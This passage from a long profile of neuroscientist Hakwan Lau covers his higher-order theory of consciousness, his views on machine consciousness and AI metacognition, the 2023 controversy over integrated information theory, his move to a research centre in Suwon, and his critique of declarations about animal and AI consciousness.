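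Such a mechanism might be in the side of the prefrontal cortex. Activity there differs between items a subject is seeing and items held in memory, even though the visual cortex represents both in similar ways.

These findings make it plausible that the brain sorts signals by source and sometimes gets it wrong, but they don't show that the sorting produces the experience. Ratings of clarity have the same ambiguity as the "seen" and "guess" buttons in the 2006 experiment, and stimulation studies provide only weak evidence that the prefrontal cortex is necessary.

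### Why red looks red

Even if a discriminator determines whether someone consciously sees red, it doesn't explain why red looks the way it does. To explain that, Lau borrowed an idea from philosophy called quality space, which describes each experience by its similarity to all the others. Red is closer to orange and pink than to blue, and a complete list of such comparisons would describe what it is like to see red. Lau told Brain Inspired that a creature whose species had only ever seen red would see it only as a flash of light.

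Lau connects this idea to his theory through the addresses. In the sensory cortex, similar stimuli activate overlapping groups of neurons, so similar experiences have similar addresses. He compares this to a dictionary, where someone who knows that one word is on page 5 and another on page 505 can tell that their spellings differ. Similarly, a mechanism that keeps track of the addresses also has information about which experiences are alike.

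Lau developed the idea in *The mnemonic basis of subjective experience* (2022), written with Michel, LeDoux and the neuroscientist Stephen Fleming. They argue that how an experience feels depends partly on implicit memory of how the brain's perceptual representations relate to one another. Fleming suggested a way to test the idea. When people and rodents move through a space, some of their neurons fire in a grid-like pattern that maps it. An earlier study had found similar activity when people navigated a "space" of smells. If the prefrontal cortex keeps track of sensory addresses, it might use such a grid whenever someone has a conscious experience. Lau called this "a very long shot", but said his group was testing it.

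The paper continued his theoretical work with LeDoux. In 2019 the two men and the philosopher Richard Brown had defended the higher-order approach in general, and in 2020 they published *Seeing consciousness through the lens of memory*. Their work on memory also extends the theory beyond vision, although Lau admits that his account of emotions and thoughts is incomplete.

Michel has done much to turn the theory into a precise philosophical position. Lau told Brain Inspired that Michel and Ned Block were among the few philosophers who could surprise him in debate with experiments he had not heard of. In 2021 Michel and Lau defended the view that blindsight is unconscious vision against Ian Phillips, who had argued that it is degraded conscious vision. If Phillips were right, Lau's theory would lose one of its main examples.

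Michel, Jorge Morales, Block and Lau extended the comparison to imagination in *Aphantasia as imagery blindsight* (2025). People with aphantasia say they have no mental images, yet can do well on memory tasks that seem to need them. If the comparison with blindsight holds, someone with aphantasia who tries to picture an apple may have the relevant visual activity but no experience of an image. Phillips and Brown, discussing Lau's earlier use of the condition, suggest that people with aphantasia may instead rely on a sense of spatial layout or on something other than images.

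### Why should sorting signals feel like anything?

A critic could accept the discriminator, the labels and the addresses, and still ask why any of this should feel like something. Phillips and Brown say it seems easy to conceive of a system with the whole mechanism and no experience. Philosophers call this gap between mechanism and feeling the hard problem. The objection is serious because the theory is supposed to explain experience, and a creature without experience could still benefit from sorting signals.

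Lau replies that the theory explains more of what it is like to have an experience than its rivals do, including why people can't reason away a headache and why red resembles orange more than blue. He also starts from a minimal definition of experience. On Brain Inspired, he suggested that seeing red might consist of being disposed to report it, for someone able to report things at all, and seeing it as different from blue and more like orange. On that definition, a system with the whole mechanism has most of what there is to explain.

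Whether the reply works therefore depends on the definition. A critic who thinks that a system could have all these dispositions and feel nothing has no reason to accept that definition. But every current theory of consciousness faces the same objection, so it gives no reason to prefer a rival theory to Lau's. In the last chapter, Lau recalls that he once expected to write a book that would solve the hard problem, and calls the idea deluded.

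Phillips and Brown raise a more specific difficulty about animals that have no prefrontal cortex. These animals' sensory neurons are presumably as noisy as human ones, yet they act effectively. If they filter the noise in some other way, Lau has to say whether that also produces experience and, if not, what is special about the human way. The same question arises for machines, since many electronic devices also filter noise from their sensors.

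### The 2017 verdict on machines

Lau had written about machine consciousness five years before the book, with Sid Kouider and Stanislas Dehaene, a leading proponent of the broadcast theory. *What is consciousness, and could machines have it?* (Dehaene, Lau and Kouider, 2017), published in *Science*, separates two meanings of "consciousness". The first, C1, is global availability, meaning that the system can use a piece of information flexibly for many purposes, including reporting it. The second, C2, is self-monitoring, in which the system keeps track of its own processing and gains a sense of certainty or error. C0 is processing that involves neither.

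Suppose the low-fuel light comes on in a car. If the signal only switches on the light, the processing is C0. If the signal also reaches the navigation system, which finds a petrol station, and the engine control, which starts to save fuel, the information is globally available. If the car also estimates how reliable its fuel gauge is, it is monitoring itself. A car could have either of the last two abilities without the other.

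Dehaene and colleagues concluded that the machines of 2017, despite recent successes, were still mostly doing what the human brain does unconsciously. They hoped the two kinds of conscious processing would inspire new designs. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in a 2025 draft of *AI and Consciousness*, summarises their article as arguing that self-driving cars could be conscious with a few straightforward tweaks. The article predates the language models that people now argue about.

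Lau's book also uses the word "consciousness" differently from the paper. In 2017 he and his co-authors counted self-monitoring as one sense of consciousness, but in the book he uses the word for subjective experience and writes that "consciousness is neither cognition nor metacognition". A machine could therefore meet the 2017 definition of C2 without being conscious in the book's sense.

### What a conscious robot would need

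Lau is a functionalist, meaning he thinks consciousness depends only on information processing and not on the material that carries it out. On this view, a robot could in principle be conscious. In the book he imagines one with colour sensors and a general system for forming beliefs. As Michel describes it, noise sometimes sets off the sensors, and a discriminator labels the signals that reflect the world. The belief system receives those labels and cannot easily overrule them. The robot might report that it knew there was nothing red in front of it but still felt an urge to believe that there was.

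The robot would also need something like a quality space. If its sensors responded almost the same way to red and blue, the two colours would be alike for the robot, even after someone told it they were different. It could judge whether yellow was more like pink or blue from its own sensors' responses, without consulting a table of wavelengths. Michel thinks a robot like this is as good a guess as any at what a conscious machine would be. Lau concedes that some readers will not accept that it has experiences like ours, but asks, "What more plausible alternatives do we have?"

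This position is in tension with one of Lau's own arguments. He objects to broadcast theories because they imply that very simple programs and robots may be conscious, but Phillips and Brown note that his theory also allows some relatively simple robots to be conscious. His defence is that most simple robots lack the mechanism, so his theory counts far fewer of them as conscious. But someone who finds it absurd that any simple robot could be conscious will still object to his theory as well as to broadcast theories.

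Machine learning partly inspired the robot's design. In a generative adversarial network, one program produces images, for example of cats, and another, the discriminator, tries to tell them from real ones. Each improves by competing with the other. Some philosophers had thought it implausible that evolution would add a separate monitor to the brain. Lau replies that engineers arrived at something similar while solving a practical problem. The comparison shows that such a monitor can be useful, but engineers use it mainly to train the image generator and usually discard it afterwards, whereas Lau's discriminator has to keep working throughout a person's waking life.

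### Knowing one's limits and having experiences

In October 2024, soon after Lau moved to Korea, The Dong-Ilbo interviewed him for *Hassabis Repeatedly Spoke About a Nobel Prize for DeepMind*. He had known Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, while studying in the UK, and Hassabis had just shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Lau said that AI could have human-like metacognition, the ability to evaluate what it knows and where its knowledge ends. His research in Nature Communications had found that AI systems can overestimate their own abilities. He proposed ways to measure and correct this, and said that training to correct it was important for widely used systems such as ChatGPT.

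Lau presented this as a matter of safety. A system that gives wrong answers with high confidence misleads the people who rely on it. But reducing overconfidence corrects only a metacognitive bias and may leave the system's metacognitive sensitivity unchanged.

Even an improvement in both would not show that the system has experiences. A language model can estimate how likely it is to have a historical date right without receiving any sensory signal to classify as real or imagined. Michel argues that in humans explicit metacognition works only on conscious perceptions, and that it may reuse some of the discriminator's computations. But a machine with good metacognition need not be conscious, because it may have learned to judge its answers in a completely different way. Conversely, Lau's robot could in principle have the required mechanism and be unable to say how confident it was about anything.

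The same caution applies to work such as *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), which brings the psychological study of reality monitoring to AI. In psychology, the term often refers to remembering whether something happened or was only imagined. A language model that could correctly identify the source of an item in a conversation would have a useful kind of self-knowledge. But this ability would not meet the conditions of Lau's theory, which concerns the classification of present sensory activity.

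Lau's view of machine consciousness is more demanding than some and more permissive than others. In *AI and Consciousness*, a draft he calls a sceptical overview of the debate, Schwitzgebel (2026) describes Lau as perhaps the leading scientific defender of higher-order theory. He contrasts Lau's approach with integrated information theory, which implies that some existing AI systems are already slightly conscious. Other researchers think consciousness depends on biology, in which case Lau's robot would experience nothing however well it was designed.

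In his 2019 essay *Is consciousness a battle between your beliefs and perceptions?*, Lau wrote that such a robot probably couldn't reason away its pain and might even appreciate stage magic. But he thought that even if we built one, we could not establish whether it was truly conscious, and that we can't be certain about other animals either.

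## The break with consciousness science and the move to Korea

Lau's complaints about his field reached the general public in 2023, in a dispute over a theory that he thinks has more publicity than evidence. The dispute began on 23 June at a gala in New York, during the annual conference of the Association for the Scientific Study of Consciousness. More than 600 people came to see the philosopher David Chalmers and the neuroscientist Christof Koch settle a bet. In 1998 Koch had bet a case of wine that someone would find a simple process in the brain that always accompanies a conscious experience. Nobody had, so Chalmers got the wine. The journalist Per Snaprud, who sat on stage with the two men, describes the evening in *Scientists Portrayed as Mass Murderers*.

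Liad Mudrik, a neuroscientist at Tel Aviv University, then presented the first results of a project that tested the broadcast theory (which its supporters call global neuronal workspace theory) against integrated information theory (IIT). IIT is the work of Giulio Tononi, a professor of psychiatry at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Tononi starts from general features of experience, such as its unity, and works out what physical properties a system must have to be conscious. He identifies consciousness with a system's integrated causal structure and measures it by a quantity called Φ (phi), which applies to a bacterium or a computer as well as to a brain.

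On the screen, results that agreed with a theory's predictions appeared in green and those that disagreed in red. IIT had more green, but the results were inconclusive, according to The Conversation's *Nobody knows how consciousness works*. Chalmers later told Snaprud that some articles had described winners and losers even though both theories had weaknesses.

Megan Peters, a neuroscientist whom Lau had mentored, was in the audience. She disliked that the team was showing its results to journalists and the public before independent researchers had reviewed them, and that it was presenting the comparison as a race. She also thought IIT was bound to do well because the experiments never seriously challenged its central claims. Whether a theory correctly predicts where brain activity will appear doesn't settle whether consciousness is integrated causal structure. The press coverage made her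 angrier because it called IIT "leading" or "dominant" and mostly ignored the dozens of other theories.

Lau agreed with her, and he also had a stake in the result. His profile on The Transmitter lists "Where is the 'posterior hot zone'?", an open review of the experiment. The posterior hot zone is an area towards the back of the cortex where supporters of IIT expect to find the basis of consciousness. Lau holds that the prefrontal cortex, at the front, is necessary, so a success for IIT would also count against his own theory.

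### The letter and the replies

Lau began drafting a protest, and he, Peters and a handful of others turned it into an open letter, "The integrated information theory of consciousness as pseudoscience". They posted it in September 2023 on PsyArXiv, a site for psychology papers that have not yet been peer-reviewed. Snaprud and The Conversation date it to 16 September, while Scientific American's *Prominent Consciousness Theory Is Slammed as Bogus Science* gives the 15th. The letter had 124 signatories, including the philosopher Daniel Dennett.

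The signatories argued that the experiment had not tested IIT's fundamental claims and so could not justify the theory's reputation. They also objected to the theory's implications. Zimmer (2025) explains in The New York Times that if any system that integrates information is conscious, even plants might be slightly conscious. According to Daily Nous' *The Study of Consciousness, Accusations of Pseudoscience, and Bad Publicity* (2023), the signatories worried that taking IIT seriously might do damage in clinical and ethical matters. They wrote that researchers had a duty to protect the public from misinformation.

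These are good reasons to criticise the publicity, but they don't establish the title's charge of pseudoscience. Pseudoscience is presented as science but isn't. A theory can have bizarre implications and flattering press coverage and still be honest but mistaken science. To support the charge, the signatories needed to show that no evidence could count against the theory's main claims. They developed that argument more fully in a later article.

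Chalmers, who doesn't support IIT, wrote on X that the theory had many problems but that calling it pseudoscience was "like dropping a nuclear bomb over a regional dispute". He thought the accusation was disproportionate, badly argued and harmful to the whole field. Lau, who was then working in Japan, called the comparison extremely insensitive. He pointed out that some signatories worked at New York University, where Chalmers is a professor, and said Chalmers was treating a junior colleague's academic opinion as mass murder. Lau's reading goes beyond the post, in which Chalmers was describing the effect of a word. Chalmers declined to comment when Snaprud asked him about it.

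Tononi also said little to Snaprud, except that some people accuse others of their own sins. Mudrik gave an example of the harm Chalmers feared. A few weeks after the letter appeared, one of her doctoral students defended a dissertation. The examiner, a neurobiologist from outside the field, began by asking why they were talking about consciousness at all, since he had just heard that it was pseudoscience. He had taken the letter's charge against one theory to apply to the whole subject.

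### The conversation in Tokyo

Mudrik and Lau did not meet in person again until the association's next conference, which more than 700 people attended in Tokyo in June 2024. The organisers had left no time in the programme for an open discussion of the letter. Mudrik sought Lau out in the crowd because she didn't like leaving things unsaid, and both let Snaprud stay and listen to their conversation.

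She told Lau that language like his affected many people. He said he had thought about this and accepted that there was a downside, but that young researchers needed to know what they were getting into. In his view, media marketing had become more important than scientific merit, and the field was "doomed". When Mudrik asked whether he really meant that it was moving in a problematic direction, he repeated that it was doomed.

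Lau then told her that he had resigned as a consciousness researcher. "I don't want to train more young researchers for this field," he said, because he didn't think it would be good for them. He had accepted a job in South Korea, where he planned to study the biology of the brain without dealing with the concept of consciousness. Mudrik called it a loss for everyone, and Lau disagreed.

Lau was talking about the prospects of people entering the field now. His own trainees had done well, but they entered it earlier, so their success is weak evidence about those prospects.

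### From "pseudoscience" to "unscientific"

Lau also told Snaprud in Tokyo that he and his co-authors were expanding the letter into a journal article. A majority of them had voted to keep the word "pseudoscience". Renzo Lanfranco, a signatory at the Karolinska Institute in Stockholm, thought it should stay in the text but perhaps not in the title.

*What makes a theory of consciousness unscientific?* (IIT-Concerned, Klincewicz and colleagues, 2025) appeared in Nature Neuroscience on 10 March 2025. Its title and main claim use "unscientific", a milder word than "pseudoscience". The abstract mentions "pseudoscience" only as a label recently given to IIT, though many of the same people had given it that label. The article has five individually named authors: Michał Klincewicz, Tony Cheng, Michael Schmitz, Miguel Ángel Sebastián and Joel Snyder. The group's 98 other members include Lau, Peters,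 LeDoux, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Ian Phillips, who disagrees with Lau about blindsight.

IIT-Concerned and colleagues argue that IIT is unscientific because its core claims are untestable even in principle. This is a better accusation than the one in the letter's title because it concerns the theory itself rather than its supporters' motives and publicity. Nobody can ask a plant whether it has experiences, and if the only evidence that it does is its causal structure, that evidence counts only if IIT is already assumed to be true.

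The same standard is awkward for Lau, who wrote in 2019 that we could not establish that a robot meeting his conditions for consciousness was conscious. He can answer that his theory is mainly about human brains, where experimenters can compare its predictions with what people report. But IIT's supporters also make predictions about human brains, and Mudrik's team had tested some of them. To distinguish the two cases, the critics have to show that IIT's predictions do not follow from its core in the way that Lau's follow from his theory.

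Tononi and his colleagues replied in the same journal. According to Zimmer, they wrote that the original letter "had much fervor and little fact". Gomez-Marin and Seth (2025) critically examined the charge in *A science of consciousness beyond pseudo-science and pseudo-consciousness* and looked for lessons that might help the field.

### *The End of Consciousness*

Lau had explained his pessimism a month before the Tokyo conference, in a lecture titled "The End of Consciousness" at the University of California, Santa Barbara, on 23 May 2024. He also wrote a preprint with that title. In the lecture abstract, he recalls that philosophers early on helped separate having an experience from responding meaningfully to a stimulus. He thinks researchers have since lumped the two together again.

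In the preprint, Lau argues that much research therefore studies the wrong thing. If general perception and cognition count as consciousness, a scientist can present an ordinary finding about either as support for a theory of experience, or even for a personal worldview. In other disciplines people can ignore exaggerated publicity, but in consciousness science, he says, it influences who gets grants and what journals publish, and in turn jobs and peer review. The confusion also benefits certain theories, whose supporters become allies, so Lau doubts anyone will clear it up.

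He blames the funding system more than individual researchers. Scientists long thought consciousness was beyond objective measurement, and public agencies invested little in it. Private foundations have given more, including the Templeton World Charity Foundation and Tiny Blue Dot, whose chief scientist, Koch, is a prominent advocate of IIT. Lau told Snaprud that the money depends on personal connections and media attention. Researchers therefore take their findings straight to journalists, who exaggerate them, and donors then fund bad science because it looks successful.

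Lau has direct experience of this system because Templeton money paid for some of his own research. That makes his account useful, but it also means that private donors did support a critic of IIT. Measuring how much publicity affects funding would require comparing grant decisions with press coverage and with expert reviewers' ratings of the same proposals.

Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth, who between them had been on several sides of the dispute, are more hopeful in *Consciousness science* (2025). Mudrik had presented the New York results, Seth had co-written one of the responses in Nature Neuroscience, and Cleeremans was a member of IIT-Concerned. They expect progress from theories that make testable predictions, large studies across many laboratories, and adversarial collaborations, in which supporters of rival theories work together on experiments to test them. They also want researchers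 to pay more attention to what experiences are like, which is close to what Lau has been asking for.

But they admit that the field seems to have reached an "uneasy stasis". A recent review counted more than 200 approaches to explaining consciousness. Yaron and colleagues surveyed experiments on theories of consciousness and found that only 15 per cent challenged a theory. Only 35 per cent were designed in advance to test theoretical predictions, and only 7 per cent tested more than one theory.

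These figures support Lau's claim that evidence constrains the theories too little. They don't show that money or the press is to blame, because scientists in any field may prefer experiments that confirm their own ideas. They also don't address his main complaint, because an experiment can test a theory's predictions properly and still fail to separate experience from task performance.

Adversarial collaboration may help with the first problem, but the New York results came from such a project. With two named theories and results shown on a screen in green and red, it was easy to report as a contest. Chalmers has since said it might have been better to release the results more quietly first, which would have kept the method and avoided some of the trouble.

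### The post in Suwon

Lau started work at the Center for Neuroscience Imaging Research, in Suwon, on 1 September 2024. The SKKU News article *Hakwan Lau, RIKEN Team Leader, Appointed Co-Director* described him as co-director alongside Kim Seong-Gi, the physicist who founded the centre in 2013. He also became a professor of biomedical engineering at Sungkyunkwan University. The Institute for Basic Science, which the Korean government funds, runs the centre with the university's support, so the job made him less dependent on private donors.

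Lau has most likely become the centre's director since then. The institute's official page, last updated in May 2025, records that he joined as co-director but lists him as director, with Woo Choong-Wan as associate director and no other leaders. The centre's introduction on the Institute for Basic Science website and the institute's May 2026 press release also give his title as director. The Transmitter's profile still has the older title, but the institute is the better authority on its own staff.

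Neuroscientists do much of their work on mice, which lack some parts of the prefrontal cortex that are prominent in primates, such as the granular lateral prefrontal cortex. Most researchers associate these areas with thinking, planning and language. In his programme, Lau wants to find out whether they also give humans a different way of perceiving the world, for example when they see something or feel pain.

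Lau's group plans to study humans, other primates and rodents, because each has drawbacks. People learn complicated tasks quickly, and research on them is the easiest to connect with disease, but scientists can rarely use invasive methods on them. Such methods are widely available for mice, but mice lack the relevant brain areas. Monkeys and other non-human primates have a more human-like prefrontal cortex and allow more precise measurements, but working with them is logistically difficult. The group intends to develop behavioural tasks that researchers can run in parallel in different species.

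The centre has powerful scanners for all of them, including a 7-tesla machine for primates and a 15.2-tesla machine for rodents. In rodents, researchers can use light to control neurons during a scan. The group hopes that animal studies will reveal the physiology behind neuro-reinforcement, which Lau is continuing to work on in Korea. Woo leads related work on measuring pain and on ways to relieve pain and anxiety.

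This work is closer to Lau's old subject than his remarks in Tokyo suggested. The centre's introduction raises the possibility that humans "subjectively experience the world differently" from mice because of their prefrontal cortex. In Santa Barbara, Lau had predicted that some of the best work on consciousness might stop carrying that label, and his own programme, which is officially about perception, fits the prediction. It also faces a problem he has described throughout his career. If a mouse and a person perform the same task with different brain activity, the difference might lie in their experience or only in how they solve the task, and it is hard to tell which because the mouse can't report what it experiences.

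### Claims about animals and AI

Lau also continued to write explicitly about consciousness. In April 2024 more than 280 researchers issued the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness, and the number of signatories later grew to 480. They claimed "strong scientific support" for conscious experience in other mammals and in birds, and "at least a realistic possibility" of it in all vertebrates and many invertebrates, including insects. Lau (2024) objected in *Premature declarations on animal consciousness hinder progress* that the declaration's background document was about subjective experience but relied on evidence of flexible behaviour, such as learning, memory and problem-solving.

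Jonathan Birch, who helped write the declaration, told Lau that the two were different concepts but might be the same in practice, or at least closely related. Lau answered that one can occur without the other. People with blindsight avoid obstacles and learn to react to threats that they say they don't see, and plants and decapitated insects show some signs of learning.

He did not deny that animals have experiences, and wrote that he would like to believe birds and other mammals probably do. But he worried about declaring agreement before anyone had a reliable measure. Statements about whether fish can feel had reportedly already made some research harder to fund, and he feared that serious people would stop taking consciousness science seriously.

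If blindsight is truly unconscious, it shows that flexible behaviour can't prove experience. Such behaviour is still evidence, since in people with undamaged brains the two usually go together. A reader of Lau's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum found it hard to imagine a more measured statement than the declaration. That is a fair defence of its claims about fish and insects, where the signatories said only that consciousness was possible and asked people not to ignore that possibility when making decisions about animals. The claim of "strong scientific support" for consciousness in mammals and birds is bigger, and Lau's objection to it is harder to answer. Some animal researchers share his view. Basile and Brown, in *Declaring Animal Consciousness Does Not Benefit Comparative Cognition*, argue that broad declarations grossly overstate the evidence and that animal welfare advocates don't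 need them.

Lau extended the argument in "The Ethical Impasse of Current Consciousness Science", published in Neuron on 26 May 2026 with Vincent Taschereau-Dumouchel, Jun Seo Hwang and LeDoux. The abstract, which appears in Neuroscience News' *Can Neuroscience Measure True AI Consciousness?*, covers claims about consciousness in animals, foetuses, AI and organoids (small pieces of tissue grown in a laboratory). Lau and his co-authors argue that most of these claims rely on "markers" that track a general capacity for information processing.

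They illustrate the problem with binocular rivalry. When an experimenter shows a face to one eye and a house to the other, the person usually sees the face for a few seconds, then the house, then the face again, although the pictures never change. Researchers can compare brain activity while the person sees the face with activity while they don't, and treat the difference as a marker of consciousness. But when the person stops seeing the face, the brain also processes it less thoroughly and may no longer identify it as a face. The marker therefore reflects lost information as well as lost experience. Lau and Passingham had tried to solve this problem in 2006 by matching accuracy. Finding the same marker in an animal or an AI system may show only that it processes information well.

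According to AlphaGalileo's *Can AI Really Be Conscious?*, the four researchers leave open whether AI, animals, foetuses or organoids are conscious. They recommend studying conditions such as blindsight and hemispatial neglect, in which brain damage leaves people unaware of things on one side that they may still process. They also warn that poorly supported claims about consciousness around 1900 provoked a backlash that helped behaviourism take over psychology, after which scientists distrusted the subject for decades.

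The criticism also applies to Lau's 2017 article with Dehaene and Kouider, which defined consciousness in machines by two kinds of information processing. And the method favoured in the Neuron paper is hard to use where the ethical questions are most pressing. Researchers know about blindsight because patients can say that they see nothing. A foetus or an organoid can't say this, so even a very good marker from human patients would require a theory of why it should apply to anything else.
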